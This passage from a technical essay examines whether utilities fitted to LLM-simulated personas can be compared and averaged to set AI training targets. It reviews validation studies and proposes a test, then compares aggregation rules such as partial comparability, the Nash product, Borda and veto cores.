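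Refusals can make a preference look weaker in a similar way. Zhou and Ackerman counted every unusable reply as half a vote for each option, which is reasonable when such replies are rare. But suppose a simulator refuses 30% of the questions it gets as one persona, perhaps because that persona's views are offensive, and picks the preferred outcome in 95% of the questions it answers. The preferred outcome's recorded share then falls from 95% to 81.5%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.64 to 0.90.

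### Strength that comes from the prompt

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play more than 30 political entities and compared their preferences among 150 US policy proposals. The persona description for an individual politician could be as short as "You are Joe Biden." Correlations between the simulated politicians' preferences ranged from 0.13 to 0.98, so their priorities differed, but correlations don't measure whether some feel more strongly than others.

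The study's political map is weak evidence that the politicians had equally strong feelings, because the program may already have standardized each politician's utilities. Without standardization, a politician with larger utilities would lie further from the map's centre. With it, every set of utilities would have the same length before centring, √150, or about 12. The map's main axis runs from about −10 to 10, which is consistent with standardization but doesn't prove it.

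Another problem is that the simulated assembly's instructions were asymmetric. Mazeika and colleagues told each citizen to draw on personal biases consistent with its profile. They also told Democrats "do not assume far left ideologies" and Republicans "do not assume moderate ideologies", which pushes Democrats away from one extreme and Republicans away from the centre. They may have intended this to offset the left-leaning tendencies they found in the models.

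This could change the scales as well as the opinions. Suppose the Republicans choose their side of a question 90% of the time as a result, and the Democrats choose theirs 70% of the time. With fixed noise, the utility gaps between the two sides are 1.28 for the Republicans and 0.52 for the Democrats, so in an assembly with equal numbers of each, the average favours the Republican side by 0.38. Pooled votes would also favour it, by 60% to 40%. Giving every persona the same variance would remove a general difference in scale between the parties, but not the changes in which policies they prefer. Comparing the fitted scales with and without the two sentences would be an easy check.

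Other studies suggest that the wording does matter. *Stable Personas* (2026) asked models to simulate people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. The specified persona explained 92% of the variance in self-reported symptoms, whereas the choice of model explained 0.3%. So a simulator can express different intensities quite reliably when the researcher specifies them. But to specify them accurately, the researcher must already know how much each citizen cares, so the answers add nothing to what was in the prompt.

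### What each persona takes for granted

Different models may assume different baseline states of the world, as in Mazeika and colleagues' example of a cure for cancer. A single simulator should reduce this problem because all its personas draw on the same knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ends on 1 December 2023, so every citizen it plays is likely to answer a question about a rise in interest rates based on the economy of that time.

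Personas' baselines should differ where their personal circumstances do. The outcome list includes becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, which would be a disaster for a surgeon but possibly good news for an unemployed welder. Giving both the same starting point would hide a real difference in their stakes. The public baseline, however, should be the same for everyone. If the simulator gives Democrats and Republicans different starting beliefs about poverty, their answers about a 10% fall in poverty will reflect differences in both factual beliefs and values.

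Rescaling cannot correct for personas that assume different facts about the world. Suppose two personas would value a cure for cancer equally, at 3, but one assumes a cure already exists and so gives the news a utility of 0. Multiplying by any number leaves that 0 unchanged. If 3 would have been the top of that persona's range, range normalization would also inflate its other preferences. Stating the relevant public facts in every question, while leaving personal circumstances to each persona's profile, would partly address the problem. If the relative scales then changed a lot, that would suggest the personas had been assuming different facts.

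### Tests of position and spread

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare simulated respondents with real ones, but most measure which opinions people hold and how widely those opinions vary. Bang and colleagues used three surveys of 622, 856 and 1,284 Americans, and had three models answer as each test respondent, given that person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the personas as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from people on every measure, and its personas had less than half the human spread of opinion within each party.

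Bang and colleagues also measured how consistent the personas were, which matters for scales fitted with fixed noise. On one survey, after calibration to the real distribution of answers, personas played by Qwen3.8-27B had 52% of the human test–retest reliability, while those played by Gemma-4-26B with the same demographic descriptions had 98%. A unit based on answer noise therefore depends heavily on which model plays the personas. If one model played half the citizens and another played the rest, averaging the results without rescaling would be a serious mistake.

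The usual ways of making personas more varied, such as telling them not to stereotype or giving them life stories, worked mainly by making their answers more random. When asked the same question twice, personas on Qwen switched sides 15% to 18% of the time, whereas people switched 8% of the time over ten days. Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on climate than most people of similar politics, and made its answers more consistent. But they adjusted consistency by the same factor for every persona, which made the average persona more realistic without showing which personas care more.

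Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether much richer descriptions help. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, they asked the same new questions of real people and of digital twins built from those people's survey answers. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human counterpart's averaged only 0.20. It was lower for political questions and for positive or negative evaluations, the kinds of question an assembly would mostly face. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

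An earlier study of twins reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that the study calculated it across questions for each person. That shows whether a twin ranks things in the right order for one person, but it isn't affected by the scale of the twin's answers. A correlation across people for each question is more relevant to intensity, because it shows whether the people who give high ratings have twins that also do.

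If a narrow spread came from shrinking every persona's intensity by the same factor, the ranking of the averages wouldn't change. It could change if some groups' scales shrank more than others'. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They measured accuracy, not scale, but their result is a reason to doubt that any shrinkage is uniform.

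*Answering the persona, not the person* found that simulated opinions also vary along fewer independent dimensions. Across 15 questions, its measure of effective dimensions was 9.67 for 12,442 respondents and between 5 and 5.4 for their counterparts simulated by two models. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) similarly found, in 1,980 simulated discussions on topics from citizens' assemblies, that groups of five agents started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Discussion brought the humans' views closer together but moved the agents' views further apart. The study measured diversity as the distance between participants' ratings and rankings, which combines what they think with how far along the scale they place their answers.

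Another approach is to ask each persona for a distribution of answers instead of a single choice. After a pilot study, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) chose this format for *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had 30 personas per demographic group each reply with percentages, such as 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C, and averaged the results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, personas inferred from shopping or film-review histories were off by 16 or 17 percentage points by one standard measure of error. Personas given only one attribute, such as "You are Male", were off by 15 points. Similarly, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that in 96% of tasks, simulating the whole group at once gave a more realistic distribution of clicks than simulating users one at a time.

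These percentages don't measure how strongly a persona cares. A persona that answers "40% for B" may be estimating the share of similar people who would choose B, whether those people care a lot or very little. Asking for a distribution makes this an explicit request for a forecast, which is sensible for predicting a survey but doesn't help decide how much weight each citizen should get.

### Tests that come closer to intensity

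The quantity people buy shows more about how strongly they care than their choice of product does, since someone who buys ten packs of noodles probably wants them more than someone who buys one. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared language models with people in a Korean experiment on instant noodles with 12 kinds of promotion. The models did reasonably well at reproducing which promotions people preferred, but they didn't reproduce the variability of the quantities, particularly the unusually large or small ones. Simulators may therefore be worst at reproducing the strongest preferences, which matter most when we average utilities. Quantity is an imperfect measure, though, because it also depends on household size and income.

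A feeling thermometer is a direct question about strength of feeling. Respondents rate how warmly they feel towards each party, and researchers compare the two ratings. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that agents with full persona descriptions had a wider gap between the ratings than respondents to the American National Election Studies. Removing only the statements about feelings towards the parties, which came from thermometer questions, brought the gap down to the human level. Removing more of the description made the gap too narrow. A researcher could therefore get nearly any gap by editing the descriptions. A matching average gap also doesn't show that the agents with the strongest feelings correspond to the people with the strongest feelings.

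Symptom questionnaires also measure intensity, in the sense of how severely someone suffers. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients' answers were too consistent with each other, which the total scores didn't show. The paper also describes an earlier comparison with a US health survey, in which simulations overestimated depression scores for most groups. So a simulator can get overall severity right but the pattern of answers wrong, and it may also get severity wrong for some groups.

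*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, records how often simulated respondents choose the ends and the midpoint of a scale, along with their test–retest reliability. How often respondents choose the ends doesn't by itself show how strongly they care, because an extreme answer combines position, strength and use of the scale. For example, someone can care strongly about a moderate position, and someone else may tick "strongly agree" out of habit.

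Resistance to changing one's mind may also be a sign of conviction. Jang and colleagues tested this using a 2017 poll in which a panel of South Koreans deliberated for three days about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from real respondents' records and had them discuss the question in groups of six. At the start, 57% of the real panellists who took a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 29% to 89% of the agents, depending on the model. The three-day session hardly changed the real panel's view, from 59.3% to 59.2%, whereas simulated discussion moved the agents by up to 18 percentage points. With all six models, the agents ended with a majority for stopping construction.

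How much the agents changed their positions is weak evidence of how strongly they held them. They moved about as much when they wrote monologues without seeing anyone else's arguments. In separate debates on other policies, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, but far fewer did so after one line restated their starting position. When Jang and colleagues presented an opposing argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of the agents switched to the opposing position. An agent may therefore keep its position only because the prompt repeats it.

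### The missing test

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists methods researchers have used to validate simulations, including comparisons of means, standard deviations, individual-level correlations and treatment effects. None of the studies above tests whether a persona with a larger fitted scale represents a person who cares more, which must be true for averaging raw utilities to work.

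To test it, a researcher could recruit several hundred people and ask each to compare the same 30 outcomes. The rule that Mazeika and colleagues use to set the number of comparisons gives about 294 pairs, which a person could answer in half an hour at six seconds each. The researcher would separately measure how much each person cares about these outcomes. No single measure would be enough, so the study might combine ratings corrected with vignettes, hours people give to a cause, and payments adjusted for income. The simulator would then answer the same 294 questions in the role of each person, using a profile that omitted all of these measurements and phrases such as "cares deeply".

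With the noise fixed, let aᵢ be the standard deviation of persona i's fitted utilities and tᵢ the corresponding person's measured intensity. The main analysis would fit

log tᵢ = c + β log aᵢ

across people. If β is 1 and the fit is close, doubling a persona's scale means doubling the person's intensity, and raw utilities are suitable for averaging. If β is 0, the scales carry no information. A value of 0.3 would mean that a persona with eight times the scale of another represents someone who cares only about 1.9 times as much, so a raw average would exaggerate the difference. A high correlation alone wouldn't be enough, since it could occur with any positive β.

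A study would need only about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, the average that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins' answers. But measurement error would make even a perfect relationship look weaker. If the reliability were 0.7 for the intensity measure and 0.6 for the fitted scales, the highest correlation we could expect would be √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65.

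The same data would first show whether how consistently people choose predicts how much they care. If it doesn't, a simulator's scales would be useless for this purpose even if it imitated people's choices perfectly. If it does, the researcher could check whether the personas add anything to a simple prediction from age, income and party. Repeating the fit with longer and shorter profiles would show whether aᵢ mostly reflects how much information the simulator was given. Repeating it with a second simulator would show whether the scales reflect the people or the model.

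Peng and colleagues have already released their data and code, and the surveys behind their twins include economic choices and 40 questions about prices. But they can't share the identifiers needed to contact the participants again, so other researchers would have to recruit new people to collect new measures of intensity.

The researcher could also test the averages directly by ranking the 30 outcomes in three ways: with the personas' raw utilities, with those utilities rescaled to equal variance, and with the real people's utilities weighted by their measured intensities. If the raw ranking matched the real people's ranking better than the equal-variance ranking did, that would be a practical reason to keep the fitted scales, even if they predicted individuals poorly. The comparison should use outcomes on which people disagree, since any weighting would give the right answer when everyone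 prefers the same thing.

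## What can be done without a common scale?

Nobody has yet shown that personas' fitted scales match how much the people they represent care, so a developer can't assume the scales are comparable. The developer could keep only the rankings that hold over a range of possible scales, multiply the personas' gains instead of adding them, or use only the order in which each persona ranks the outcomes.

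### Letting the weights vary

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability of people's welfare and none. Many ordinary judgments fall in between. Most people would say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, though they couldn't say how many times less. Sen lets the weights on people's welfare vary within some set, and society ranks x above y only if x has the higher weighted sum for every choice of weights in that set.

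We can try this on the three-persona example, starting from the range-normalized utilities and letting each persona's weight lie anywhere between 1/k and k. If k is 1, the weights are equal and B wins. For a larger k, the weights least favourable to x are 1/k for every persona that prefers x and k for every persona that prefers y. Let G be the total utility gap among those that prefer x, and L the total among those that prefer y. Then x always wins if G/k > kL, which means

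k < √(G/L)

| Ranking | G | L | Holds while k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.7 | 1.195 |
| C over A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.118 |
| C over D | 1.2 | 1 | 1.095 |
| B over C | 1.1 | 1 | 1.049 |
| B over D | 0.3 | 0 | no limit |
| Any other outcome over E | at least 1 | 0 | no limit |

A and D tie at equal weights, so we can't rank them if k is above 1. We can rank B above C only if we know the weights to within about 5%.

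The band should probably be wide enough to include the other normalizations that people defend. Variance normalization requires a k of at least 1.15, and mean–min requires at least 1.41. At k = 1.41, the only conclusions left are that B ranks above D and that E ranks last, and no persona disagrees with either. So in this example, partial comparability adds nothing to unanimity unless we already know the weights quite precisely.

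The worst case is less relevant to a large assembly if errors in the weights are independent. Suppose 110 of 200 personas prefer x by half their range, and the other 90 prefer y by the same amount. x is guaranteed to rank above y only if k is below 1.106. But if we draw each weight independently between 1/2 and 2, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, x ranks above y more than 99.9% of the time. The worst case matters more when the personas on one side of a question systematically have more at stake.

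*Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) lets a person's weight vary between decisions, giving more weight to someone who feels strongly about a particular pair of options "relative to some norm". For personas, the developer would have to supply the norm.

A partial ranking also leaves gaps in the training data. The developer could omit the unranked pairs, but the model would still have some preference within each pair, carried over from earlier training or generalized from other pairs. Training the model to choose 50–50 would be worse, because that would treat ignorance as indifference and can be inconsistent. For example, with k at 1.1, B and C are unranked, and so are C and D, but B ranks above D. No utility function can make B equal to C, C equal to D, and B better than D.

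### Multiplying gains

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over a fallback outcome d:

N(x) = [u₁(x) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(x) − u₂(d)] × … × [uₙ(x) − uₙ(d)]

If we replace persona i's utilities uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, the two bᵢ terms cancel and the persona's gain is multiplied by aᵢ. This multiplies every option's product by the same aᵢ, so the best option doesn't change. Aziz mentions that Spliddit, a website for dividing goods fairly, uses a method based on this product.

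The product also favours equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but for a pair with one person from each half, the first response has a product of 4 and the second has 3.

In the three-persona example, let E be the fallback, since it is worth 0 to everyone. Each of the other outcomes gives at least one persona no gain, so every product is zero. Only a lottery can give all three something. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C, the personas' expected gains in range-normalized units are

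g₁ = a + 0.3b + 0.2c, g₂ = c, g₃ = b

(D is left out because B is at least as good for everyone.) At the best lottery, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must not raise the product. This requires each outcome's utilities, divided by the personas' expected gains, to have the same sum. Averaged over the lottery, each persona contributes 1 to that sum, so it must equal 3:

A: 1/g₁ = 3

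B: 0.3/g₁ + 1/g₃ = 3

C: 0.2/g₁ + 1/g₂ = 3

The first equation gives g₁ = 1/3. The others then give g₃ = 1/2.1 and g₂ = 1/2.4, so the lottery is 47.6% B, 41.7% C and 10.7% A. P1's raw utilities would give the same lottery, even though they are three times as large.

The fallback has a large effect on the result. The table shows the best lottery for three fallbacks, including F, the outcome that P3 rates at −9 and the other personas rate at 0.

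| Fallback | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10.7% | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| A random draw from A to E | 16.8% | 52.4% | 30.8% |
| F | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

If F is the fallback, every other outcome gives P3 a gain of at least 9, so an extra unit for P3 hardly raises the product of gains, and P3 gets neither of its favourites. If D is the fallback, P3 starts with its best outcome and can't gain, so no lottery has a positive product unless it makes someone worse off.

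In real bargaining, the fallback is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Simulated citizens aren't bargaining, so the developer has to choose a fallback for them. The status quo is the obvious candidate, but Mazeika and colleagues' list includes outcomes such as a cure for cancer and receiving a kayak, which have no obvious shared starting point. The developer could instead use the model's behaviour before training, but this would give an advantage to personas that already like that behaviour.

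Like normalization, the Nash product gives full influence to personas that barely care. If we add P4 again, with its single preference of 0.01 for D, and use E as the fallback, the best lottery becomes 50% D, 31.25% C and 18.75% A. Adding P4 raises D from 0% to 50% and eliminates B.

Even a satisfactory lottery doesn't provide a utility function to train on. Its probabilities specify how often to pick each outcome but don't measure how much better one is than another, and they don't rank D against E because both get zero. We could instead use the weights implied by the best lottery, which are 1/g₁, 1/g₂ and 1/g₃, or 3, 2.4 and 2.1. With these weights, A, B and C all score exactly 3, D scores 2.1 and E scores 0. A model trained on these scores would be indifferent between A, B and C, and the scores would give it no incentive to choose them in the lottery's proportions. The calculation also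 relies on expected utilities, which Thurstonian fits only approximate.

### Using only rankings

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) make an early case for using rankings to avoid the need for a common scale. They consider an automated system that acts for several people, each with a reward function that scores what the system does. The system follows a policy, which is a complete rule for choosing actions. The researchers reject adding the reward functions and picking the policy with the highest total, because rewards inferred from behaviour have the same arbitrary scale as personas' fitted utilities.

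There are far too many policies to rank one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the system takes each action in each situation. A person's score for a policy is the fraction, by volume, of the space of possible policies that the person ranks lower. A score of 0.9 means that the person prefers the policy to 90% of the possible ones. Adding people's scores gives a continuous version of Borda scores. Alamdari and colleagues also propose maximizing the lowest person's score, which they call the max-quantile rule.

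They prove that, for any number of people, some policy scores at least 1/e (about 37%) with everyone. Each reward function separates better policies from worse ones with a flat cut through the space. Any flat cut through a convex shape's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy at the centre meets the guarantee.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. To judge fairness, they range-normalized each person's results and calculated the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for adding rewards and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. With ten people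 who cared about random sets of warehouses, it was 0.20 for adding rewards, 0.10 for Borda and 0.06 for max-quantile.

The experiment shows that adding rewards gives very poor results when their scales are arbitrary. It doesn't show that rankings work better than normalized utilities, because it didn't test a sum of range-normalized rewards. It also used range normalization to decide which results were fair.

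In the three-persona example, both Borda and max-quantile choose B. Every persona likes B at least as much as 80% of the outcomes, counting B itself, while every other outcome gets 60% or less from at least one persona. P2's 80% hardly shows that P2 is satisfied with B, though, because it consists entirely of outcomes that P2 doesn't care about.

### Vetoes for minorities

Other rules let groups block outcomes. Under the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, a group with 30% of the voters can block an outcome if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) tried this with personas in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. For each of six American political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote a statement for each of 100 personas, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The researchers applied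 several voting rules to a random 20 personas and 20 statements, then measured how far the winning statement fell short of the veto guarantee for all 100.

The veto rule, which is designed to meet the guarantee, had an average shortfall of 0.0008 on abortion. The shortfall was 0.0075 for Borda, 0.061 for a randomly chosen statement, and 0.087 for plurality, which counts only first choices. On all six topics, Borda came second to the veto rule and plurality did worse than random choice. Borda is therefore a reasonable substitute for the veto rule by this measure, at least for simulated preferences.

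Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which alternatives are included, since a group's power is a share of that set. They suggest weighting alternatives by how likely a language model is to produce them, but say that voters would have to find the weighting broadly acceptable. Normalized utilities have the same problem, because they depend on which outcomes are listed.

In the three-persona example, the veto core excludes no outcomes, not even E. The personas are indifferent between so many outcomes that no group agrees on enough better alternatives to block any outcome.

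Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, address this weakness by also asking which options each person finds acceptable. An acceptability threshold doesn't require a common unit, because it moves with a person's utilities when we rescale them. In their approval-weighted veto core, a group S that finds an option unacceptable blocks it if

size of S / number who accept the option > 1 − share of options that all of S prefer to it

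Suppose our personas accept anything they value above 0. P2 can then block A, since 1/1 is greater than 1 − 1/5. P1 can block D, and E fails because nobody accepts it. B and C remain. This is sensible, since the personas' preferences give little basis for choosing between them.

Dong and colleagues compared their rules with a version of relative utilitarianism on five sets of preferences. In 27 of 60 tests based on priorities for kidney transplants, the utilitarian rule accepted an option that some group could have blocked with less than its proportional share of vetoes. This happened in 12 of 319 tests on a second dataset, 3 of 600 on a third, and none on a fourth. The approval-weighted rule never accepted such an option, but it is guaranteed not to, so the comparison mainly shows how often the utilitarian rule conflicts with this idea of fairness.

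Protecting minorities more leaves majorities with less power. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules with an adjustable parameter for this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the parameter's value.

### When one persona has more at stake

Discarding intensity can make average utility much lower than it could be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average utility a rule achieves with the best available average. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the utility gap multiplied by a sharpness factor β. If each person answers one question, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best average when β is large, which is about a fifth at a β of 10.

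Maximal lotteries achieve this limit. They choose a lottery that no other lottery beats, on average, in head-to-head votes. In the three-persona example, any mixture of A and B qualifies, even though only P1 likes A, because A ties with each of B, C and D, one persona to one.

Gölz and colleagues note that the loss would disappear if they could ask each person the same questions many times, since the choice frequencies would reveal their utilities. A researcher can do this with personas. But the argument uses the same β for everyone, which amounts to assuming that choice noise provides a common unit.

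A rule that gives the same answer after any rescaling can't respond to real differences in stakes, as the earlier choice between a flood wall and a park shows. The river persona would lose 50 units without the wall, and three hill personas would each gain 1 from the park. With only these two options, Borda amounts to a majority vote and picks the park. The veto core also picks the park, because the three hill personas can block the wall while the river persona can't block the park. If building nothing is the fallback, the Nash product gives the wall a 25% chance, and would do so even if the river persona stood to lose 5,000 units.

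A longer list of outcomes can help under Borda. Suppose the river persona ranks the wall first and the park last out of ten outcomes, while each of the three hill personas ranks the park just above the wall. The wall then gains nine points over the park from the river persona and loses only three from the hill personas. But this works only because the river persona places the eight other outcomes between the two. With the simulated assembly's vote shares, the hill personas would win three to one whatever else was on the list.

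Partial comparability can handle this case because it allows outside evidence. After range normalization, the two options are one unit apart for every persona, so the wall wins if the river persona's weight is more than three times each hill persona's. A developer who knows that a house is at risk only needs to be confident that its owner has more than three times as much at stake, and doesn't have to decide whether the number is 10, 50 or 200.

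### What a developer could publish

Whichever method a developer uses, other people should be able to see how much it affects the result. At a minimum, the developer could publish the normalization, the full list of outcomes, and the outcomes whose ranks change under other normalizations. The developer should state how the fitting program sets the unit of utility, since "raw" utilities may already be standardized. A developer who uses the Nash product should also publish the fallback.

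For the three-persona example, the table compares the ranks under range normalization with the highest and lowest ranks under eight rules: the raw mean, the six normalizations described earlier and Borda.

| Outcome | Rank with range normalization | Highest rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (tied) | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 (tied) | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

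Five of the ten pairs of outcomes change order under at least one rule. For a list of 500 outcomes, the developer could report the share of the 124,750 pairs that change order, along with √(G/L) for each pair to show how far the weights could move before that pair's order might change. This requires no more answers from the simulator, because every rule uses the same fitted utilities. Publishing each persona's fitted means and variances would let other researchers try their own weights.

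The same check would make tests of the trained model more informative. A developer could report the model's agreement with the target separately for pairs that every rule ranks the same way and pairs whose ranking depends on the rule. High agreement on the first group would show that the model had learned preferences that hold under every rule, while high agreement on the second would show only that it had learned the developer's way of weighting the personas.

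Developers could also train models on targets from several rules and see whether the models behave differently. They wouldn't have to average utilities, since *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training objectives whose best solutions correspond to various classical voting rules. The paper makes no claims about whether training would reach those solutions, so developers would have to check the finished models. If the models gave the same answers to users' questions, the choice of rule would matter little in practice. Otherwise, developers could publish the questions on which the models differed.
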